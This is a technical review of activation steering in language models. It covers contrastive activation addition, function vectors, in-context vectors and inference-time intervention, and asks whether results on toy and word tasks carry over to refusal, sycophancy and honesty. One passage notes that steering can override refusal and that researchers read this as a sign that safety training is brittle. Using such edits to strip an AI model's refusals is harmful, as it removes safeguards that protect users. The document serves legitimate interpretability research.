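# Whether activation steering results on toy tasks carry over to refusal, sycophancy and honesty

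## What activation steering is and what it would mean for a result to carry over

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Researchers hope to use it on three behaviours that matter for safety: refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and honesty. Much of the evidence that steering works comes from simpler settings, such as small artificial networks, requests for the antonym of a word, and questions with two lettered answers. Whether those results carry over to the three safety behaviours depends partly on what "carry over" means, and researchers use the idea in at least four ways.

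### The edit

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in many steering studies, has 32 layers. The list that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing the list. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running activation the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer includes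 attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream into another's.

Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a term of their own:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a fixed list of numbers the same length as h) and α is the steering strength, or dose. The later layers then compute with h′ in place of h. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The formula doesn't specify which layer to edit, which tokens to edit or how large α should be, and experimenters usually choose these by trying many combinations.

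In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early version of activation steering that needed only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

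One pair makes for a noisy vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method that most later work builds on or compares itself with, averages over many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and wrote each one out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter. They recorded the activation at the letter in both versions and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

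v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Suppose the residual stream had two entries and there were two questions. The positive activations are (3,1) and (2,2), and the negative ones are (1,1) and (0,2). Both differences are (2,0), so v = (2,0). The second entry varies between the questions but not between the two answers to a question, so the subtraction removes it. Steering a new activation of (1,1) with α = 0.5 adds half of v, which is (1,0), and gives (2,1).

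The same small example shows two weaknesses. If "A" were the positive answer in every pair, v would encode the letter A along with the behaviour, because averaging cancels only differences that balance out across the pairs. The push is also the same wherever the activation starts, whether or not it is needed, so an activation already at (3,1) moves to (4,1), further out than any of the examples. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They found that large multipliers degraded the written text, so they restricted the range of multipliers.

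Activation steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models represent the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are directions. For the same reason, a direction for one feature in one model is no evidence of a direction for another feature or in another model. Another formulation covers concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as male and female. It holds that the differences between the members of each pair lie in a shared subspace, that a linear classifier can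 read the concept from the activations, and that adding a vector to the activations can change the concept. Steering relies on the third claim, which a classifier's success does not guarantee by itself.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs only approximate linear structure, as long as it is stable enough to give predictable effects. That is reasonable, but it means researchers have to measure case by case where steering works, because theory will not settle in advance whether a concept like sycophancy behaves as "opposite of" does.

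### Three other constructions

To build function vectors, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave a model prompts full of worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and kept the few with the largest average effect across tasks (10 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters). The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Experimenters typically add it about a third of the way through the model's layers. This method needs a task with a known right answer because it selects heads by their causal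 effect on that answer, unlike CAA, which selects for contrast between two kinds of text.

In-context vectors, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, are built from contrast pairs, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. They use the main direction of the differences between pairs, whereas CAA uses the average difference. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, add the vector to the residual stream at all layers and all tokens. Panickssery and colleagues describe the original method as an edit to attention activations, so the name may cover more than one procedure. In-context vectors have an adjustable strength, but function vectors in practice do not, because the model produced incoherent text when Brumley and colleagues tried to vary theirs.

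Inference-time intervention edits the outputs of individual attention heads before they join the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to predict whether the answer in the text is true. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output by ασθ, where θ is the head's "truthful" direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the number of standard deviations. After sweeping K and α, they chose 48 heads and α = 15. The best θ was the difference between the average true and average false activation, the same idea as in CAA. They also tried random directions, a check that many steering papers omit. On LLaMA-7B, a random direction barely changed the main score (31.2% against 30.5% unsteered), while the difference of averages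 at the same α raised it to 42.3%, so in this case the gain can't be explained by a push in just any direction.

### The case for steering

Proponents first point to how little data and compute steering needs. Turner and colleagues' method uses two prompts, and Li and colleagues could locate truthful heads and directions with as few as 40 examples. Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues class it as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and stress that it is local and reversible, since removing the vector restores the original model.

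Researchers have reported that steering affects honesty, sycophancy and refusal. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, Li and colleagues raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. Panickssery and colleagues report that adding or subtracting a steering vector moved all seven behaviours they tested, including sycophancy and refusal, in the intended direction when GPT-4 rated written answers. They say the method "minimally reduces capabilities", and Turner and colleagues likewise report that their method preserves performance on other tasks.

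"Minimally" may understate the loss of general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues measured general knowledge as the average probability that Llama 2 13B gives to the correct one of two options, on 570 questions from the MMLU benchmark. The unsteered model scores 0.63. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers the score to 0.58, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowers it to 0.57. Chance is 0.50, so these drops remove more than a third of the model's margin over chance, and they occur in the direction a safety team would want to steer. Each of the seven vectors lowered the score in at least one direction, with a largest drop of between 0.02 and 0.06, although adding the vector raised the score by 0.01 or 0.02 for five of them. The sample is small, and the results do not establish that the loss is negligible.

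Proponents of steering are cautious about how much it can do. Li and colleagues say their method is nowhere near sufficient on its own for truthful answers. Ostermann and colleagues score adaptation methods on eight criteria. They give vectors built from differences a plus for reliability and for specificity, which is how far steering leaves everything other than the target unchanged. They give these vectors a zero for generalization, which means the evidence is mixed, thin or heavily dependent on the task.

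### Where researchers test it

The cleanest setting is an artificial network whose designers know every feature it has to represent. Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) used one in *Steering Clear* so that they could vary task difficulty and the amount of data. They acknowledge that their network had no features in superposition (overlapping directions that let a network store more features than it has dimensions) and that they ran no experiments on language models.

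One-word tasks in real language models, such as giving an antonym, a capital city or a past tense, are also toy tasks, as are arithmetic tasks. Each has a small, known set of right answers, so a program can mark them. Multiple-choice questions about a behaviour are also easy to mark, but they test a different kind of subject. In one item from the CAA data, the model is asked whether it consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, with "yes" as (A) and "no" as (B). The score is the probability of the letter that matches the behaviour.

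Free text has no answer key, so open-ended behaviour needs a judge, usually another language model. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists two things for the judge to rate, steering success and coherence (whether the text stays readable and on topic). Multiple-choice tests measure only success, as accuracy on the target option. They need no judge, but they miss a common way in which strong steering fails, because a choice between A and B cannot come out garbled or repetitive. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls open-ended generation with a model as judge the standard setting for steering, but adds a multiple-choice experiment to show that its conclusions do not depend on a biased judge.

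Tool-using agents are the furthest from toy tasks. Their results depend on when they act as well as what they write, for example on whether they run a search before answering. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) has to measure how often the steered agent calls a tool, whether those calls fall on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and what resources the extra accuracy requires.

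### Four senses of carrying over

In the weakest sense, a result carries over if the method works again on a new target. For example, someone gathers pairs for a different behaviour, uses CAA to build a new vector and finds that it steers the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a study of this kind, finds that vectors built with different prompt formats differ in direction and performance, though all have a positive effect on average. Success shows that the method is general, but each new vector still needs to be tested.

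In a stronger sense, a result carries over if the same vector works in a new setting. To test this, the experimenter keeps v fixed and changes the inputs. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector from lists of examples and applied it to ordinary sentences. Panickssery and colleagues built vectors from lettered answers and used them on free text. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* reports this kind of transfer for one vector, extracted once, that controls calls to a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. This is the sense that matters to a developer, who will build and tune a vector on a test set and then apply it to prompts from users that look different.

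Carrying over can also mean that methods keep the same ranking. A benchmark of toy tasks is useful for choosing a method even if its absolute scores are uninformative, provided that the best method on those tasks is also the best on behaviors such as refusal. But the ranking can change between tasks. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors did better than in-context vectors on one-word tasks but worse on detoxification and on turning negative text positive.

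Last, harmlessness may not carry over, because a vector can keep its full effect in a new setting while its side effects grow. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines, and for part of the comparison they moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The steered concept often came through as strongly as before, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. Their summary measure, retention, is the average gain in the new languages divided by the gain in English, with both gains computed from a score that combines concept, relevance and fluency. A retention of 0.7 could therefore mean a weaker effect, or a similar effect with less fluent or less relevant answers, and a developer would need the separate scores to distinguish them.

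None of these implies the next. For example, a method for making steering vectors may work for every behaviour anyone tries but produce vectors that fail outside the format used to make them.

Most steering studies test only the first and weakest sense, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) observes that they often cover just a few behaviours or small task sets, such as sentiment, safety and personas. Even studies that compare formats tend to build a new vector for each. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied five behaviours first as multiple-choice questions and then as free text, building new vectors for the free text from 128 pairs of full written answers per behaviour. They also found that a low-compute method of choosing the layer mostly still worked after the change of format. Their design can show that the recipe works in both formats,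 but not whether a vector built from lettered answers would have steered the written ones. The main early evidence on that question is still an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who took it as a sign of the technique's versatility, though Hundia and colleagues cite it as a report of limited transfer.

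## Artificial networks and state-tracking puzzles with known answers

A steering vector built from multiple-choice answers may have little effect on open-ended ones for several reasons. There may have been too few contrast pairs, the steering strength may have been wrong, the behaviour may not lie along one direction, or the vector may only have made the model favour a particular answer letter. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody knows in advance how it represents sycophancy or honesty. Researchers therefore also study steering in systems where they know the right answer and, in some cases, the steps that lead to it.

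### Edits that a fixed vector cannot make

Krasheninnikov and Krueger used multi-label classification, in which a network assigns each input a value on several attributes at once, as one might label a block by colour, size and shape. They compared steering vectors with more expressive edits that use projections, so that the change to an activation depends on the activation itself. They made the steering task harder by packing more features into each dimension of the activations, steering more attributes, and giving the steered attribute more possible values.

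Steering vectors did worse as the task became more complex, while the more expressive edits did poorly only when they had too little data. With little data, steering vectors usually did better than those edits, however complex the task. This is likely because they have fewer numbers to estimate. In a residual stream with 3,584 entries, a vector has 3,584 numbers and an unrestricted matrix has nearly 13 million. Steering work usually relies on few examples, so the result partly favors fixed vectors.

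More data cannot always rescue them, however. Suppose a network stores an attribute with three values as −1, 0 and 1 along one axis, with equally many inputs at each, and an experimenter wants to move every input to the middle value. The usual difference of averages, target minus others, gives:

v = 0 − (−1 + 1)/2 = 0

Adding this vector does nothing at any dose. A better estimate of v would not help, because inputs at −1 need a push of +1, inputs at 1 need a push of −1, and one fixed vector cannot supply both. If three quarters of the other examples sat at 1, v would be −0.5, which moves the inputs at −1 further from the target. Clearing the coordinate does work. With u a unit vector along the axis, the edit

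h′ = h − (u·h)u

removes whatever the activation has along u, and all three values land on 0. This is still an addition, but the added vector now depends on h.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* develops this idea in the same kind of toy classification setup. Its method adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. It beat fixed vectors when steering required more complex transformations and when the space of activations was constrained, but it needed more data on easy tasks. Layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers also use, helped both methods significantly.

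The problem disappears when a concept has only two values. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding the difference between the two averages is the best edit, in the least-squares sense, among a broad family of linear edits for moving activations from one value to the other. Most steering studies contrast a behaviour with its absence, so they would not have the three-value failure. But a developer may want the middle of a range, such as a tone between curt and gushing. If a model stores that range along a line, a vector built from "moderate" against "everything else" could be close to zero, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept.

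The toy setup has no continuous features. It also lacks superposition, in which feature directions overlap, and this makes it less informative about side effects. For example, if three features share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, pushing an activation one unit along one direction lowers its reading on each of the other two by half a unit, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) links the side effects of steering to this interference and distinguishes features that overlap incidentally from those that share dimensions because they are related in the data. Related features are the harder case for safety work, because a vector against flattery might also disturb ordinary politeness, and more careful averaging would not remove an overlap that the model has learned. A toy network without superposition can therefore show that a fixed vector fails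 to reach its target, but an absence of side effects there is little evidence that steering would affect only its target in a language model.

At least one failure predicted from small networks also appears in large ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses simplified transformers with linear attention to study task vectors, single activations that each stand in for a list of worked examples in the prompt. The analysis implies that a task vector cannot handle general bijection tasks, which pair the items of two sets one to one. In practical language models, task vectors for the "to uppercase" version of this task produced the correct letter but could not distinguish uppercase from lowercase. The prediction carried over because it concerned a limit on what one vector can express, and because the larger models seem to learn the task in a similar way.

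### How the effect grows with the dose

Even when a steering vector points in the right direction, researchers must still choose how strongly to apply it. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, called for a theory of why and when steering should work. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) provides part of that theory for vectors computed as a difference of averages.

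Taimeskhanov and colleagues start with a heavily simplified language. Each concept is a separate set of tokens. For example, nine tokens might be divided into the concepts "lowercase", "uppercase" and "Greek letter". Every context contains tokens of only one concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context of its own concept. In their equally simple model, each distinct context has its own freely adjustable activation, one matrix turns activations into scores for the next token, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. The model has no attention or normalization. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of tokens.

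Under these assumptions the effect of steering has a compact form. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Adding αv multiplies the probability of z by e^(αM(z)), after which all the probabilities shrink or grow together so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

For example, when steering towards joy, possible next words include "ecstatic" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1 and "table" with M = 0.

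| Dose α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The probability of "happy" rises at first, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower dose than tokens inside it. Target tokens with the highest M keep rising at every dose. The total probability of the target concept also keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve. A judge who asked only whether the text expresses joy would therefore prefer α = 3 to α = 1, even though at α = 3 the model uses one word almost exclusively.

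The theory also covers cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts real text. For small doses, cross-entropy rises with the square of α, so doubling the dose roughly quadruples the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption of perfect training, since any change to a model that already fits its data perfectly must make the fit worse. An increase in cross-entropy is also not always damage. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* points out that a model steered away from toxicity should become worse at predicting toxic text.

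The simplified model wrongly predicts that cross-entropy keeps growing at very large doses. A transformer normalizes the residual stream before it scores the next token. When αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, normalization removes its size and leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores then depend on v alone, so the model assigns the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and cross-entropy levels off. They suggest finding the dose at which this kind of collapse begins, searching only below it, and choosing the dose with the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Since the bumps peak at different doses in different contexts, the best dose for one prompt may not be the best for another.

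They tested the predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts that included lying and sycophancy. The bumps and the U-shaped rise in cross-entropy around zero appeared across models. The prediction of an S-shaped curve was "more often true than false", and the curve was less clean for lying than for joy. Steering at early layers produced the main exceptions.

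To draw the S-shaped curves, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every dose and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each expressed the concept. Under the judging instructions, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a nonsensical sentence. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", part of the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

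This way of scoring suits some behaviours better than others. At a very high dose of the sycophancy vector, the most likely next words included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable", which a flatterer might well use. For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are words about lying. A lie needs no special vocabulary, since "Paris" is an honest answer to one question and a false answer to another. The evidence that dose curves carry over is therefore good for topics and moods but weak for honesty, where the assumption that a concept is a set of tokens fails most clearly.

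### An edit that changes a state

Both lines of work score steering by the model's output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied what happens between the edit and the output, using a puzzle in which every intermediate step has a known right answer.

In the puzzle, the model reads a starting state and a short sequence of moves among eight states, and must give the final state. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. One version uses the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Its eight states are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, where the letter (or the 1) is the visible part and the sign is the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the current state from the left.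 Starting at 1, i followed by j leads to ji = −k, while j followed by i leads to ij = k. Both sequences end at the same letter with opposite signs, so a model cannot find the sign by counting moves. The other version uses the symmetries of a square in the same way.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move before giving its final answer. At the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, they edited the residual stream at layer 12 of 28. They took the average activation for the state with the opposite sign, subtracted the average for the current state, and added only the part of the difference inside a small subspace. The written text stayed the same, so it might still read k while the activation encoded −k. If the next move is i, the correct continuation is −j from k and j from −k, so the model's next sign shows which value it used.

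The model continued from the edited state on 80% of test items in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces, or in directions outside the chosen subspace, scored about 2%. An edit with no effect scores close to zero, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because the model continues correctly from the original state, which always gives the opposite sign on these items.

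A high score could still mean that the edit supplied a ready-made answer. To check, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move, and the model's next state changed with it. The rate of answers matching the actual move was 0.57 higher than the rate matching the alternative move in the quaternion version, and 0.68 higher in the square version. In another control, they replaced the constructed edit with an activation from a real walk that had passed through the opposite state and then continued differently. The model followed the current move on 80% of items in the quaternion version and 90% in the square version, and followed the other walk's continuation on the rest.

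These controls rule out a fixed answer, but not an edit that only makes later layers reverse their next output. The hidden bit acts as a sign, so flipping it always flips the correct next bit, whatever the move, and such an edit would pass the same tests. Simple reversal is unlikely, because an ordinary activation from another walk worked as well as the constructed edit, and there is no reason for that activation to contain a reversal signal. A puzzle whose hidden part had three or more values could settle the question more directly.

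The edit worked only on models trained on written-out intermediate states. Shih and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same moves and final answers without those states, and the same edit left it at chance, as it did the original model before fine-tuning. A second model family, Mistral 7B, reproduced the positive result with agreement of 93% and 94%, again only after training on written-out states. The model also used the state differently in two nearly identical puzzles. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the square version, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking four together removed 69%.

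Even within the puzzle, the effect weakened in the quaternion version under more natural conditions. In the main test, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own trace, they could score only the runs that were still correct at that point, 46% in the quaternion version and 77% in the square version. The next step agreed with the edited state in 66% of the scored quaternion runs and 90% of the scored square runs. The quaternion result missed the 70% threshold they had set in advance for success, although the final answer still followed the edited state in 72% of the scored quaternion runs.

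### Function vectors that change an answer

Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with function vectors, which are built from the outputs of a few influential attention heads. Vectors derived from lists of examples transferred poorly to the model's written traces, so the team derived new ones from the traces. The new vectors moved the next state to the target on 64% of new items. By that score, they look like a somewhat weaker version of the state edit.

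The two edits had little in common inside the model. The function vector's push was more than twice as large as the other edit's, and the cosine between the two pushes was about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. Only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers convert the function vector's push into a change of state, or that the model keeps a second copy of the state elsewhere.

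Ordinary word tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so the team tested a weaker prediction. If a function vector recreates the activation the model naturally has during a task, then transplanting that natural activation should also work, and so should the vector at a natural size. For each model, they chose one task on which steering worked well. Qwen2.5-7B turned verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English words into Spanish. Each test started with a prompt whose worked examples had shuffled answers, and the natural activations came from the matching prompt with correct answers.

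The table gives the main results over 64 new prompts per model. A score of zero means the edit did not make the right answer more likely relative to an alternative, and a score of one means it helped as much as replacing the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
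| Natural activation, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Matched random control | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At the strength where they worked, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to that natural size. The transplanted activation also had almost no effect.

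That last result is less surprising given that the attention heads that supplied the vectors sit deeper in both models than the layer where the team added them. The model's own activation at that layer therefore cannot yet contain what those heads will write. A function vector may supply early, and very strongly, something that the model normally produces later. Shih and colleagues allow for this, noting that the task state could be spread over several activations or built later. Their experiment rules out the possibility that the vector restores the natural activation at that layer in one step, but it does not show that the model never produces the vector's content on its own.

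The vector was much more specific in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the other directions of equal size did little for the right answer. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one. With only a random control, an experimenter would have seen 0.544 for the intended vector in Qwen against 0.175 for the random one, and concluded that the vector was specific to the past tense. The two cases also differ in task, layer and dose, so they do not show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen.

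Further tests ruled out some simple accounts of what the vectors do. When Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect vanished, even though the layers in between had processed the vector. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until about layer 18 or later to subtract it, so the vector had not quickly set up a task state that could persist without it. In another test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the team then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If the vector represented "give the correct answer", its effect should have switched with the labels, but it did not.

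The scoring compared the right answer with only one alternative, so it could not detect broken text. With multipliers of 15 and 10, the vectors may make the model favor the right word over the alternative and still be unusable when it writes freely.

### What the same answer leaves open

Shih and colleagues distinguish between controlling a model's output and changing its internal state. An edit that changes the output gives control. To show that the edit has changed a state, an experimenter must also vary what the model has to do next and find that the new result follows from the edited value. Similarly, a teacher would need to set a different sum to tell whether a pupil can add 7 and 5 or has memorised the answer. Their state edit passed this test. For the word tasks they had only weaker tests, and the function vectors failed them.

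The distinction matters for behaviours that nobody has tested yet. Suppose a vector makes a model admit more often that it does not know something. If the vector changed how the model assesses its own knowledge, the model should also search for the answer when it has a search tool, and should hedge in a summary it writes later. If the vector instead made phrases like "I'm not sure" more likely, neither of those would follow, and the model might start to hedge about things it knows. Both kinds of vector could earn the same score on the questions used to tune them. Researchers cannot repeat the quaternion test on refusal, sycophancy and honesty, because these behaviours have no multiplication table that fixes the right next step. They can still vary the follow-up task and check whether the change in behaviour carries over.

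In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation has zero probability of landing on one. Even a vector designed to hit such a point at one token will almost surely miss at the next. They also tried to recover matching prompts from steered activations and to imitate steering with long lists of examples in three widely used models, and found no match.

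Mishra and colleagues conclude that producing a behaviour by steering is not by itself evidence that a user could produce it by prompting. This matters for refusal, where researchers often take successful steering as a sign that safety training is brittle. However, the theorem concerns exact matches and holds for random vectors of any size, including ones too small to change a single word, so it does not distinguish harmless edits from drastic ones. The size comparison by Shih and colleagues is more informative about that distinction, but it covers two tasks, at one layer each.

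## Simple word and arithmetic tasks in language models

Word and arithmetic tasks are an easy way to compare steering methods, but the comparison is useful only if the method that does best on them also does best on broader behaviours. Brumley and colleagues found evidence against this, as the ranking of function vectors and in-context vectors reversed between the two. The details of their experiment help explain the reversal.

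### Two methods change places

Most of the experiments used Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four tasks were functional, requiring a precise output: give an antonym, give a synonym, name a country's capital, or capitalise a word. Two were behavioural: turn a toxic sentence into a clean one (detoxification), and follow a negative review with positive text. Function vectors came from the 20 most influential attention heads and were added at layer 11 of 32.

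A program scored the functional tasks by checking whether the first word of the answer was right. Two classifiers scored the behavioural tasks, one detecting unsafe text and the other detecting positive text. Function vectors scored highest on all four functional tasks but were outscored on both behavioural ones.

| Task | Unsteered | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
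| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Positive sentiment | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The function vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on sentiment. On average it also did so on detoxification, but those results varied by about 33 points between runs, so the drop is hard to interpret.

The in-context vectors scored well on behaviour but reduced the quality of the text. Brumley and colleagues measured fluency with an entropy score that falls as text becomes repetitive. On sentiment, it fell from 3.52 without steering to 2.37 with the in-context vector, compared with 3.45 with the function vector. They graded only outputs that scored above 2.0 and ignored any vector for which fewer than 60% of outputs passed, so the 96.2% figure covers only text that was readable enough to grade. One steered model answered a toxic sentence by repeating the same answer label, which avoids insults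 without producing a sentence. Another answered a complaint about a car rental firm with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!", which a sentiment classifier counts as a success.

In-context vectors also depended heavily on the layout of the examples. A question-and-answer layout gave the behavioural scores above but often made the model produce broken text. Plain pairs of sentences gave much more fluent text and a somewhat weaker effect. For capitalisation, plain pairs failed, scoring 25.9% against 66.5% for the question-and-answer layout. Sentiment scores also varied widely with the choice of examples, even when their number and the steering strength stayed the same.

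The comparison slightly favoured the in-context vectors, because Brumley and colleagues tried several steering strengths and example counts for them and reported the best results, but ran the function vectors at their standard settings. The function vectors did better on the word tasks despite this disadvantage, which may partly explain why they did worse on the behavioural tasks.

### Heads and layers

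Brumley and colleagues base their explanation on the causal effect of single attention heads on the right answer, the measure used to select the heads for a function vector. The function vector worked well where the top 20 heads had a large effect, as for capital cities, and badly where they had a small one, as for detoxification. On this account, a few heads carry out a precise word task, but no similarly small part of the model carries out a broad change of manner. In-context vectors summarise activations across the whole model, which suits a change of manner, but a single direction in those activations is unlikely to contain the exact mapping from each country to its capital.

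The account fits the data, but the effect on behavioural tasks may be low partly because of how it was measured. A rude sentence can be made polite in many ways, whereas a word like "hot" has one obvious antonym. A head that makes the model politer in general might therefore barely help it predict the first word of the one rewrite used as the answer key.

A further experiment suggests that function vectors did hold some information about the behaviours. Moving the vector from layer 11 to the middle of the model raised average behavioural performance by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21.36%. None of the alternative placements improved the functional tasks, and the text began to lose coherence when the vector was added at more than two layers. Todd and colleagues had chosen a layer a third of the way up the model because it worked for word tasks, but it was the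 wrong layer for tone. A developer who tunes the layer on antonyms may therefore underrate how well a method works on other tasks.

These results come from six tasks, two methods and essentially one seven-billion-parameter model. Brumley and colleagues did not test refusal, sycophancy or honesty. Detoxification comes closest to a safety behaviour, but a classifier can often recognise toxicity from the words alone, which is not true of lies. The reversal therefore does not show which method would work better on refusal.

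The word tasks also gave an early sign that changing the format can weaken steering. Both kinds of vector were less accurate when the same words appeared in ordinary sentences. Function vectors still made the model much more accurate than the unsteered model on every task, while in-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and lost nearly all of it on others.

### More models, less agreement

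*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested twelve tasks on six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Its vectors are called function vectors but are closer to CAA vectors, since each is the average activation after 15 correct examples minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. At the best layer and strength, steering produced the right plural 85% to 100% of the time, the right past tense 82% to 98%, and the right antonym 74% to 88%, but it flipped the sentiment of a sentence only 4.5% to 19.8% of the time.

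These vectors involve no selection of heads, so their failure on sentiment counts against the idea that head selection alone explains what Brumley and colleagues saw. But the scoring differed. Nadaf counted an answer as right only if it contained the expected text, which is strict for a rewritten sentence, whereas a sentiment classifier accepts any positive sentence. A vector that reliably made the model positive could score near zero under Nadaf's rule and near 100% with a classifier.

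Nadaf also found that a vector taken from prompts with one wording, such as "The opposite of X is", usually worked on prompts with another, such as "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym accuracy was 73.8% with the original wording and 74.4% with new wordings. Translation from English to Spanish lost the most accuracy, falling from 83.3% to 65.6%. The vectors did carry over to a new setting, but it was an easy one because every prompt named the task. They helped the model do what the prompt already specified, whereas steering a model to refuse a request, or to contradict a user who wants agreement, means working against the prompt.

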